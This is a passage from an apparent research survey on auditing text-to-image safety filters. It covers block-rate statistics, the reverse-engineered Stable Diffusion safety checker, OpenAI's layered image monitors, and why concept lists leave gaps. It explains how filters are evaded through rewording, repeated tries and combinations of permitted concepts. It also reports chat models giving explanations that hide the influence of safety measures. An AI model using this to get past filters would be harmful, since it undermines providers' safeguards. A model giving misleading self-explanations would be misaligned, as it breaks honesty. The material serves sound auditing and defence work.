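The researchers accepted a case only if the original model drew the cat on request, did not draw one when asked for a dog, and no longer drew the cat after the edit. A detector can mistake similar objects for each other. Motorcycles scored up to 0.41 on the bicycle detector, so the researchers set the cut-off for a bicycle at 0.6. When testing a filter, the replacement must also not be covered by the rule being tested, which makes a cigar a poor replacement for a cigarette. Trying a second replacement is a simple precaution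 in case a separate rule blocks the first one, such as a pencil.

Changing one concept can mean changing several words. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to add, remove or replace a single concept and then repair the sentence. For example, replacing the man with a woman in "a man and his son" also changes "his" to "her". Replacement is usually safer than removal, because a shorter prompt gives the image model more freedom. When the researchers removed words for relations and actions, GPT-Image's pictures matched their prompts less well, even though no filter was involved.

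Matched prompts can also produce pictures that differ in more than the concept being tested. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models to make a face look gay or straight. In a pilot, the models sometimes added a partner or a rainbow pin, so the researchers told them not to add people, flags or symbols. Without such an instruction, an output filter could block a picture because of the additions.

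### Crossing several concepts

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen concepts. Datta and colleagues crossed four ethnic labels with two sexual orientations and applied all eight requests to 1,002 AI-generated faces. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused 24% of the 8,016 requests even after five tries, while Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image refused five. The OpenAI model refused requests with "gay" more often than those with "straight", and requests with "Asian" or "Hispanic" more often than those with "Black" or "White". Every face received every request, so differences between the faces cannot explain these gaps. The OpenAI model's refusal rate also varied from 17% to 30% across the three datasets the faces came from.

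Crossing also reveals interactions, in which the effect of one concept depends on another. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* combined 280 everyday prompts with 31 pairings of country and language. DALL-E 3 refused almost no prompts except political ones. Of those, it refused 72% for mainland China, 50% for Russia and less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Neither politics nor China alone produced such a high rate. But the prompts about mainland China were in Chinese, so the cause could be the country, the language or both. Testing an English prompt that names China and a Chinese prompt that names no country would separate the two effects.

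Logistic regression estimates how the concepts in a request affect the odds of a block, which are the number of blocks divided by the number of passes. For example, if an imaginary service sometimes blocks harbour scenes, an auditor could request 100 scenes with only a lantern added, 100 with only a kite, 100 with both and 100 with neither.

| The scene contains | Blocked | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 of 100 | 1/9 |
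| A lantern | 50 of 100 | 1 |
| A kite | 20 of 100 | 1/4 |
| Both | 90 of 100 | 9 |

The model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁L + b₂K + b₁₂LK,

where p is the blocking probability, L is 1 if the prompt contains a lantern and 0 otherwise, and K does the same for the kite. Here a = ln(1/9) = −2.20, b₁ = ln 9 = 2.20, b₂ = ln 2.25 = 0.81 and b₁₂ = ln 4 = 1.39. In other words, a lantern multiplies the odds by 9 and a kite by 2.25. Without the pair term, the odds for both together would be 1/9 × 9 × 2.25 = 2.25, or a blocking probability of 69%. The observed odds are four times as high.

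If the requests are independent, the 95% interval for that factor of four runs from 1.3 to 12. Estimating pair effects takes far more data than estimating single effects. With only 20 requests per row, the interval would run from 0.3 to 49, which is compatible with no interaction.

The same table can help show whether the filters check for concepts separately or together. If one filter checked for lanterns and another, independently, for kites, their chances of letting a prompt through would multiply. A lantern reduces the pass rate to 50/90 of its usual level and a kite to 80/90, so 0.9 × 50/90 × 80/90 = 44% of prompts with both should pass and 56% should fail. A block rate of 90% instead suggests a check that considers the two together, as a policy might require when two permitted things are harmful only in combination.

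Ten concepts have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. An auditor can send a random selection of the combinations and still fit all 56 terms (an intercept, ten concepts and 45 pairs), but few natural prompts hold ten concepts, and the 723 concepts of a full map have 261,003 pairs. Testing pairs only among concepts flagged in a first round is more practical. Regression on prompts collected from users, where the auditor doesn't choose the combinations, can fail completely. For example, if every cigarette in the data is in a sailor's mouth, no calculation can separate the cigarette's effect from the sailor's.

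When a service's word list blocks every prompt with a lantern, the odds are infinite and the estimate of b₁ grows without limit. A prior that pulls extreme values inward solves this. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) fit a regression in which concepts of the same category share a prior on the size of their effects, but not on the direction.

### Asking a model to name the guilty word

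A language model's answer about which word caused a block deserves little trust, as an experiment by Matton and colleagues shows. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. The researchers revealed gender's influence by swapping the applicants' genders and keeping everything else the same. The model then chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time, and still never mentioned gender.

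In their larger test, which used questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures on their answers. In an image service, the chat model that answers the question may also not be the component that blocked the request. If a separate classifier blocked it and returned only its decision, the chat model's explanation can only be a guess.

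The chat model's guesses can still save work if the auditor treats them as hypotheses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model propose a small edit that would change its own prediction, then tests whether the edit does so. An auditor can do the same with a harmless prompt that a filter has wrongly blocked. If the chat model gives "cigarette" in "cigarette trousers" as the cause, the auditor can test that guess with a matched prompt that says "narrow trousers" instead.

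### What came back instead of the picture

So far we have recorded only whether a request passed or failed, but a request can fail in several ways, and each points to a different part of the system.

| Outcome | What the auditor receives | Likely source | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the text | A sentence or an error | Chat model or input filter | Reword the request without changing the scene |
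| Withheld image | An error after the image model has run | Output filter | Repeat the same prompt with other seeds |
| Blank image | A picture of a single colour | Output filter or technical fault | Send a harmless prompt with the same settings |
| Silently altered image | A good picture without the concept | Rewriter or suppression in the image model | Read the rewritten prompt |
| Inability | A poor or missing rendering of the concept | Image model | Run the model without filters |

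Some services' error messages identify the stage that blocked the request. With other services, a refusal that arrives faster than the service can draw a picture probably came before generation. Repeating a request can also help narrow down the source. When Datta and colleagues sent identical requests five times, the OpenAI model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A fixed word list applied to the user's own text would give the same result every time, so at least some of those refusals came from a component with randomness in it or from a check on that component's output.

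The log should keep the raw response as well as whether the request was blocked. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that describe pictures, sorts refusals into empty responses, general disclaimers and explicit statements that the model will not answer. Qwen2-VL mostly gave disclaimers, while Phi-3.5-Vision more often explicitly declined. A search for phrases like "I cannot" would have undercounted Qwen2-VL's refusals and made the two models look more different than they were.

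Silent alterations are the hardest to detect. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) call them "soft erasure" and define them by a score of 2 or less, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how fully the returned picture carries out the requested edit. They tested three open-weight editors on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. In one of their examples, a request to show the person as a wheelchair user returned the portrait unchanged. The score doesn't show why the edit failed. The editor may have learned to avoid wheelchairs, or it may be bad at adding them.

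If a service returns the rewritten prompt, the auditor can check whether the rewriting removed the concept. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* also gives the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriter, so any systematic difference between the resulting pictures must come from the rewriting. In that test, rewriting mostly added things, such as kangaroos for Australia. For each model, 13 to 15 terms became significantly more common in descriptions of the pictures, and only one or two became rarer. The method works only if the provider returns rewritten prompts, which xAI's system stopped doing around March 2026.

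### Blocked, suppressed or never learned

If the rewritten prompt still contains the cigarette but the picture does not, the image model itself left it out, though not necessarily because anyone intended it to. When *IMPLICIT-Bench* prompted the open-weight model Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every sampled picture showed a man. An auditor who saw this in a hosted service could mistake it for a rule about women. The benchmark also identifies attributes that pictures rarely convey, such as nationality and sexual orientation. Even when two prompts named opposite attributes, both pictures showed the right one in at most 12% of cases. For such concepts, the map should record only visible refusals, since a picture can't show whether the model complied.

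With access to a model's files, an auditor can test what it has learned without relying on its pictures. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, developed such a test for models that users have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on pictures of their own, and shared online. It needs the original base model and a few reference pictures of the concept. The auditor adds known noise e to each picture and has both models predict it. The comparison is the average of

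|e_tuned − e|² − |e_base − e|²,

where e_tuned and e_base are the two predictions. If the fine-tuned model has learned the concept, its error on these pictures falls relative to the base model's. To decide how low is low enough, Yuan and colleagues compute the same quantity for pictures of unrelated concepts and look for outliers.

The auditor usually does not know which word the model's maker attached to the concept. This matters most in the early, high-noise steps of image generation, where the prediction depends heavily on the prompt. Those steps also best separate learned concepts from unrelated ones, so the method keeps them but replaces the fine-tuned model's layers that bring in the text with the base model's, which reduces the effect of a wrong prompt. For the later steps, it uses the whole fine-tuned model.

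On 690 models from the sharing site Civitai, the test was right 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the category. In a controlled trial on celebrities it was right 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the best alternative, which searched for an effective prompt and classified the pictures. Many of the errors on Civitai models involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film. The method assumes that nobody has tried to hide the concept.

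Suppose a website runs one of these models and returns pictures without a certain character. If the test finds the character in the model, the website's filters or rewriter are the likely cause. Otherwise, the model probably never learned the character. The test is less useful for a missing cigarette, because it measures what fine-tuning added, and fine-tuning adds little about cigarettes to a base model that can already draw them. In that case, it is better to generate pictures from the model files with all filters off. An auditor can do neither with a closed service, and has to report a missing concept as unexplained.

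A model that never draws a concept may still be able to draw it. Shi and colleagues applied six erasure methods to their 13 concepts, which gave 67 usable combinations of method and concept in which the edited model no longer drew the concept. They then added a fixed pattern derived from the original model to the edited model's internal activity, without changing the prompt or the parameters. The concept returned often enough to meet their criterion in 40 combinations, made up of 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. Because the pattern carries information from the original model, the result does not prove that the knowledge survived the edit, but it does show that a concept's absence from a model's ordinary pictures is weak evidence that the model cannot draw it.

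Their detectors also counted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. Three people who judged a sample found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 after a random pattern of the same kind.

A blank image counts as a block in the map unless a technical fault caused it. An altered image should count as a block only when there is evidence that the provider's system removed the concept. Without that evidence, it should go in a separate column.

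### Correcting the labels

With tens of thousands of responses to sort, an auditor will have a language model label most of them, and it will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real blocks that it labels as blocks. Its specificity is the share of other outcomes that it labels correctly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate p and the observed rate q, a standard result in the study of measurement error:

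q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the observed block rate is 0.80 and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the true block rate is 0.70/0.85 = 0.82. Out of 100 requests, about 82 would really be blocked. The judge would correctly identify 78 of those and wrongly count 2 of the other 18 as blocked.

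The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The error is much larger for a permitted concept that the service blocks 1% of the time. The same judge would give a block rate of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 11%, and about nine-tenths of those blocks would be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong if one post in a thousand breaks the rules. Estimates of over-blocking therefore need a judge with very high specificity, or a person who checks every reported block.

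The judge's errors shrink the difference between two block rates by a constant factor. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives this factor as sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85. An observed rewording gap of 60 percentage points would thus mean a true gap of 71. The derivation assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful for filters. Explicit requests may mostly produce plain refusals, while reworded ones may produce more silent alterations, which are harder to label. Seo and colleagues found that AI judges overrated how well edits had worked. On the same 500 pictures, the AI judges gave the editor Step1X-Edit an average of 3.90 out of 5, and people gave it 2.97. If sensitivity fell to 0.60 for reworded requests and the true block rate was 50%, the measured rate would be 35%, and a correction that assumed a sensitivity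 of 0.95 would lower it to 29%. The auditor should measure the judge's errors separately for each wording, on a random sample of the audit's own responses.

The human-labelled sample used to measure the judge adds uncertainty. With 100 real blocks and 100 other outcomes in that sample, and 96 independent requests in the audit, the corrected estimate of 0.82 has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.93. The uncertainty is much greater with a weak judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the correction divides by 0.20, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and also considers an estimator that starts from the human labels. In its simplest form, this estimator takes the block rate that people found in a random sample and adds the difference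 between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on that sample. If people found 78%, and the judge's rate was 77% on the sample and 80% overall, the estimate is 81%. This estimator needs new human labels for each service, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old ones as long as the judge makes the same errors on the new service's responses.

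## What open code and company documents reveal

Most services keep their filters private, so an outside auditor needs thousands of requests to learn what a filter blocks. But when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, the release included a safety checker, an output filter whose code anyone could download. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used that code to work out how the checker flags images and which concepts it looks for.

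### How Stable Diffusion's safety checker decides

The checker uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Both produce embeddings in the same space, so the embedding of a dog photograph lies close to the embedding of the words "a dog". A program can therefore compare a finished picture with a list of words without using the prompt.

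For each picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the checker goes through four steps:

1. It computes the picture's CLIP embedding.
2. It compares this embedding with three "special care" concepts by cosine similarity. If the picture is close to any of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the next step.
3. It compares the embedding with 17 forbidden concepts, each of which has its own threshold.
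4. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

In symbols, the checker blocks a picture x if, for at least one forbidden concept i,

cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ − d.

Here cᵢ is the concept's embedding, tᵢ is its threshold, and d is 0 unless the picture is close to a special-care concept. With a threshold of 0.20 and a reduction of 0.01, both invented for this example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 would pass unless it also came close to a special-care concept. All three special-care concepts describe children, so the checker is stricter when a picture seems to show a child.

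The code contained only the embeddings of these 20 concepts, not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues guessed the words by running lists of candidate terms through CLIP's text encoder and looking for identical or similar embeddings. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts and two of the three special-care ones, and close matches for the rest. After releasing the paper, they learned that LAION, a group that compiles image datasets, had the list in plain words in one of its own repositories, which confirmed the guesses. The developers said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. This left people who built products on Stable Diffusion with no easy way to find out what its checker covered.

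### Reading a list compared with sampling

All 17 forbidden concepts concern nudity or sex rather than violence or gore, and the researchers' requests for violent pictures went through. The list shows at once every concept that the developers left out. An auditor who could only test the generator by sending requests would need about 300 of them to reach a similar conclusion about a single violent concept, and would have to think of that concept first.

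The code also shows that when a picture is close to a special-care concept, the filter lowers its thresholds, but only for the 17 sexual concepts. The code and the concept list are therefore enough to predict, without sending a request, that the extra strictness for pictures of children does nothing about violence. Rando and colleagues confirmed that violent pictures of children also passed the filter.

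The list doesn't show how often the checker errs. An unlisted concept can still cause blocks if its pictures lie near a listed one. The researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, using different random seeds, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. When they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the listed concept "NSFW" (not safe for work), which can't be predicted from the list alone. The size of this error is uncertain, since the 95% Wilson interval for 8 blocks in 15 runs is 0.30 to 0.75.

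The checker also misses concepts that are on the list. CLIP's embedding summarises the whole picture, so a forbidden element in a busy scene affects the embedding only slightly. If the list contained "cigarette", a close-up of a burning cigarette would probably score higher than a crowded harbour where one sailor smokes. Rando and colleagues suggest checking parts of the picture separately, or training CLIP further so that explicit content affects the embedding more. They looked for examples of both kinds of error but did not try to measure how often either occurs.

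With open code, anyone can run the checker on thousands of labelled pictures without paying a service, and the same picture always gets the same result. The similarity scores show which concept caused a block, so testers don't need matched pairs. The scores also show how close a picture that passed came to being blocked.

Rando and colleagues argue that providers should document their filters and publish the known failures, because computer security should not depend on keeping a system's parts secret. They also worry that a hidden list can conceal censorship. The objection that a published list helps people get around it is weak for Stable Diffusion, because a search through word lists was enough to uncover the hidden concepts. It is stronger for a hosted service, where outsiders can't download the embeddings and have to infer the list from blocked requests.

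### OpenAI's monitor

Research presented at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium found that DALL·E 2 relied on a blocklist, while DALL·E 3 used a language model to revise prompts. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still includes blocklists, along with classifiers, among the company's tools for detecting harmful material in real time. But in OpenAI's newer image services, a model that reasons about policy does much of the screening.

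OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes the monitor as a "safety reasoning model" that takes in both text and pictures. Separate classifiers screen each request first, and then the monitor checks what enters the image model and what comes out of it.

By September, when OpenAI published the card for Images 2.5, it had replaced the first-stage classifiers with checks by a language model. It had also added a joint analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt to catch malicious edits. Separate checks can miss these edits, because a portrait and an instruction can each look harmless but together produce a forbidden picture of a real person.

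Neither card includes a list of concepts or the text of the monitor's policy, so readers cannot look for missing concepts as Rando and colleagues did. The cards give error rates, which the Stable Diffusion code could not.

### What each layer caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and let the model draw a picture for each. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and, by consensus, found that 685 (22%) broke the rules. OpenAI then determined which of the 685 the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught. It did the same for thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. Subtracting the published totals from one another gives the following breakdown.

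| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |

An outsider could not run this test, because a service that blocks a prompt never shows the picture that prompt would have produced. In standard mode, the image layer, which is the final check, caught 129 of the 156 forbidden pictures that the prompt layer missed. The prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 that the image layer missed.

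Two layers help most if they fail on different requests. If their errors in standard mode were independent, both would miss about 87 × 156/685 = 20 pictures. Both actually missed 27, and chance could just about explain the difference. In thinking mode, the expected number is 56 and the actual number is 58. The layers therefore seem to fail almost independently on these prompts, which is close to what a provider would want. It is less clear how well they would block reworded requests, because the card does not separate prompts that name a forbidden concept from prompts that only describe it. Its figures give the coverage for one mix of adversarial prompts, but not how much rewording changes that coverage.

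OpenAI's headline figure is the share of safe output, which counts a picture as safe if it follows the rules or if a filter layer would have caught it. This share was 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode, although the two filter layers together caught 96.1% of forbidden pictures in standard mode and only 87.5% in thinking mode. The shares were similar because only 6.7% of thinking mode's pictures broke the rules before filtering.

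OpenAI explains that it trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. This probably also accounts for the lower catch rate, since the forbidden images that remain are likely to be subtler. The training also produces more silently altered images, so an auditor who counted only refusals could wrongly conclude that thinking mode permits concepts it avoids drawing.

All these numbers depend on the grader. Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes, but a grader that consistently fails to recognise some kind of violation will miss it all ten times. Those pictures then count as safe, so missing them doesn't count against the layers. If the grader and the monitor miss the same kind of violation, the catch rate will be too high, and only people checking a sample of the pictures could reveal the error.

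### Rates by category in Images 2.5

The September card divides the results of a similar test into nine policy categories. The next table gives the figures for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models. The last column shows blocked prompts as a share of all prompts that ended in a block or an unsafe picture.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
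| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

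This table is close to a sensitivity map from the company itself, but it covers nine broad categories instead of hundreds of concepts. It also shows that block rates are easy to misread. The block rate for sexual prompts is almost ten times that for political ones, yet the catch rates in the last column are nearly the same. Most political prompts led to acceptable pictures, so there was little for the filter to block. Some blocked prompts might also have produced acceptable pictures, in which case the true catch rates are lower.

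OpenAI does not state how many prompts each category contains, but the percentages imply a minimum. For extremism, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 2.56% of the prompts, which requires at least 39 prompts, with one unsafe picture. If the set is that small, Sunburst's 0.00% means none in 39, and by the rule of three the true rate could still be almost 8%. For sexual content, the smallest possible set has 193 prompts. With that set, the number of unsafe pictures would have fallen from four for Images 2.0 (2.07%) to one for Sunburst (0.52%).

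The low figure for wrongdoing also rests on few cases. The smallest set that fits has 245 prompts, of which the service blocked 25 and answered seven with an unsafe picture. The 95% interval for the share stopped is 61% to 89%. That whole range is below the 95% share stopped across all prompts, so this category deserves a closer look from an outside auditor.

OpenAI compared the new models with Images 2.0 using McNemar's test, which is appropriate because every model received the same prompts. No difference in the rate of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, overall or in any category, so the filters may have let unsafe pictures through as often as before. But Sunburst produced significantly more safe pictures and significantly fewer blocks overall on these prompts.

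The two cards also give different figures for Images 2.0. In April, 27 of 3,112 prompts, or 0.87%, led to an unsafe picture that neither layer caught. In September the figure was 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the change, but notes that the September results apply only to that test set and the configurations it tested. A different selection of prompts, a stricter grader or changed safeguards could each have caused it. Since one company's figure for the same model can nearly double between documents, comparing figures from different companies is of little use unless they used the same prompts and grader.

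### The missing over-blocking rate

Neither card shows how often the filters block harmless requests, although OpenAI published a score of this kind in 2025 for image generation in GPT-4o. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI achieved its high rates of safe output by blocking more harmless requests.

The grader in the April test found 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures acceptable. OpenAI could partly answer the question by counting how many of these the two layers would have blocked. This would be a harsh test, since every prompt was meant to produce a forbidden picture.

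Even a low rate of mistaken blocks would affect many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its services. One mistaken block for every thousand images would mean 4 million a week.

For biological risks, OpenAI reports in the April card that its monitor's recall and precision on a set of 772 images are comparable to those of its text filters, but it gives no figures. Precision is the share of blocked items that really break the rules, so it falls when a filter blocks harmless ones. It also depends on how common violations are, so a figure from a test set full of forbidden images can't be applied to daily use. In a November 2026 model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, OpenAI (2026) evaluates the classifier both offline and in live use, and discusses its precision in live use. A similar evaluation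 of the image monitor would provide the missing information about its precision in daily use.

### Errors that name the stage

Company documents describe averages, but an error message can help to explain a single block. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error returned after a request for a television aerobics show with hosts in goth make-up. The message gives the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual". It also classes the failure as a user error, which helps to distinguish it from an outage. Because the message includes the stage, an auditor does not have to infer it. Google Cloud's separate signals for blocked prompts and blocked images provide the same information.

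With the stage in the log, an auditor can estimate a blocking probability for each filter:

p(block) = p_in + (1 − p_in) × p_out,

where p_in is the probability of a block at the input stage and p_out is the probability that the output filter blocks a request that got past it. Suppose the auditor sends 100 explicit and 100 reworded requests for a cigarette.

| Wording | Blocked at input | Reached the output filter | Blocked at output | Total blocked |
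|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 90 | 10 | 6 | 96 |
| Reworded | 20 | 80 | 48 | 68 |

The rewording gap is 28 percentage points, and all of it arises at the input stage. The output filter blocked 60% of what reached it under both wordings. An auditor who divided its blocks by all 100 requests would get 6% for the original requests and 48% for the reworded ones, and would wrongly conclude that the output filter is much stricter with reworded requests. The provider would need to repair the input filter and could leave the output filter alone.

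The category is less useful than the stage, because the developer cannot tell from "sexual" whether the leotards, the poses or something else in the picture caused the block. Only matched prompts can settle that. The user also complains that the API blocked such requests even at its "low" moderation setting, whereas ChatGPT always produced the picture. This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason to record the route (API or ChatGPT) and the moderation setting with every entry in a map of blocked concepts.

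### How long a map stays current

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, eight weeks after publishing the system card for Images 2.5. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The 69,000 requests for a full map would take almost five days even at six seconds a picture, the fastest speed OpenAI quotes for the new version. An auditor who then checked the labels by hand and ran a second round on the flagged concepts could easily finish after the next release.

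A filter can also change while the version number stays the same. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies. An auditor who tests a service in its first week may therefore find higher blocking probabilities than users will see a few months later.

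## Why a finite list of concepts leaves gaps

A provider can fix a badly set threshold or a poorly trained classifier. Some researchers argue that a list of forbidden concepts would still miss requests after these fixes, because a request can be worded in too many ways, because permitted things can combine into a harmful scene, or because a filter has less computing power than the model it protects. These arguments rest on different premises, not all of which hold for image generators.

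### Many wordings for one picture

A filter that matches words will miss some forbidden requests if people can ask for the same picture in many ways, the list contains only some of those wordings, and the generator can produce the picture from many of the others. How many requests it misses depends on how often people use wordings that are not on the list.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to ask for a cigarette, and the use of each is proportional to 1/rank, so that people use the most common wording twice as often as the second and 100 times as often as the hundredth. A list of the top k wordings then covers

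(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)

of all requests.

| Wordings on the list | Requests covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 200 | 79% |
| 473 | 90% |
| 688 | 95% |

The first 50 entries cover most requests, and the next 150 add less than a third as much coverage. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With 10,000 wordings instead of 1,000, the top 50 cover only 46% of requests. If use instead falls off as 1/rank², the top 50 of 1,000 wordings cover 99%, leaving hardly any gap.

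Real prompts only partly fit the model. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, studied logs from three early generators, the largest with 2.2 million Stable Diffusion prompts. About 1.8 million of those were unique, so a list of whole prompts would be useless. The frequencies of whole prompts followed the 1/rank pattern, known as Zipf's law, except at the very top, but the frequencies of single terms fell more slowly than 1/rank among common terms and more quickly among rare ones. If the wordings of one concept behave like single terms, a short list covers less than the model predicts, but a long one gets close to full coverage sooner. The researchers counted every term, including "of" and "detailed", so their results don't show the curve for any one concept. A provider should probably still take its list from users' prompts, because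 more than half of the terms in the Stable Diffusion log were missing from a vocabulary that the researchers built from a million image captions.

A filter that compares embeddings doesn't need to list every wording of a concept, and a wording too obscure for the generator's text encoder won't produce a cigarette. The gap therefore contains only wordings that produce the blocked image but that the filter fails to catch. A better filter shrinks this gap, and experiments with synonyms can measure what is left. But lowering the similarity threshold to catch more wordings also increases over-blocking.

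### What repeated tries do to a blocking probability

People also change their wording after a refusal. Suppose 100 people ask for a picture of a cigarette, and the list of 50 wordings blocks 60 of them. Half of the 60 give up, and the other 30 try again with a wording that is not on the list. The list has now blocked 60 of 130 requests, so its coverage has dropped from 60% to 46%, and it has stopped only 30 of the 100 people. If the 30 instead pick a new wording at random from the original mix, the list blocks 18 of them again. Its coverage is still 60%, but it has stopped 48 people rather than 60. Coverage can therefore stay the same while more people get the picture.

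If the service blocks each try with probability b, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in k tries is

1 − bᵏ.

If a filter blocks each try with probability b = 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten tries gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Almost two thirds of users who try ten times would therefore succeed. To keep that share below 5%, the provider would have to block 99.5% of single tries.

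People usually try several prompts, even when no filter has blocked them. Xie and colleagues counted a median of four prompts per session on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion, compared with one query per session in web search. If each try independently has a 10% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of five does is 41%.

The tries are rarely independent, though. If a service always blocks nine wordings in ten and never blocks the tenth, then sending one randomly chosen wording ten times still gives only a 10% chance of a pass. For a case between this and full independence, suppose each user has a fixed blocking probability drawn from a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which also averages 0.9. The chance of at least one pass in ten tries is then 1 − 9/19 = 53%. Lasting differences like these always bring the figure below 65%, because the passes concentrate among the users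 or wordings that were likely to get through anyway. Successive prompts do have much in common. In the logs, the median prompt had 20 to 26 terms, and people changed a median of three to five of them between one prompt and the next.

Users who learn from refusals are more likely to get a request through. If a user learns enough from each refusal to lower the blocking probability by 0.1, from 0.9 on the first try to 0.5 on the fifth, the chance of a pass within five tries is 85%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of defences for chat models, found that attackers kept discovering new ways to phrase a request and eventually broke every defence except a check on the output. Providers can adapt too, for example by limiting the number of tries or reviewing accounts with many blocks. A sensitivity map doesn't show any of these effects because it gives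 the probability for a single request.

### Harm in a combination of permitted things

The argument from combinations is that a filter that checks each concept separately will not block a picture if every concept in it is allowed, even if the combination breaks policy. For example, a policy might allow pictures of cars and bottles of wine but prohibit a picture of someone drinking from the bottle while driving.

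Zhang, Liang and colleagues (*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, 2026) tested this on a large scale. They had a language model propose pairs of concepts while playing people of different occupations, faiths and ages. Experts kept 51 pairs in which each concept was harmless alone but the combination suggested something harmful. Another language model then wrote prompts in sets of three, one with both concepts and one for each concept alone. Screening left 5,851 combination prompts and 11,702 single-concept prompts. The researchers ran these on ten text-only models and used a trained classifier to judge whether each picture showed the requested concepts and whether it was harmful. Four of the models show the pattern.

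| Model | Showed both concepts | Showed both and was harmful | Harmful share of pictures with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48% | 41% | 86% |
| SDXL | 77% | 72% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared safest mainly because it often failed to draw both concepts. When both concepts appeared in the image, each of the ten models produced a harmful scene at least 85% of the time. Every model drew the requested concept for at least 83% of the single-concept control prompts. OpenAI's GPT-image-2, accessed through its API, produced a harmful combination for 84% of 510 text prompts.

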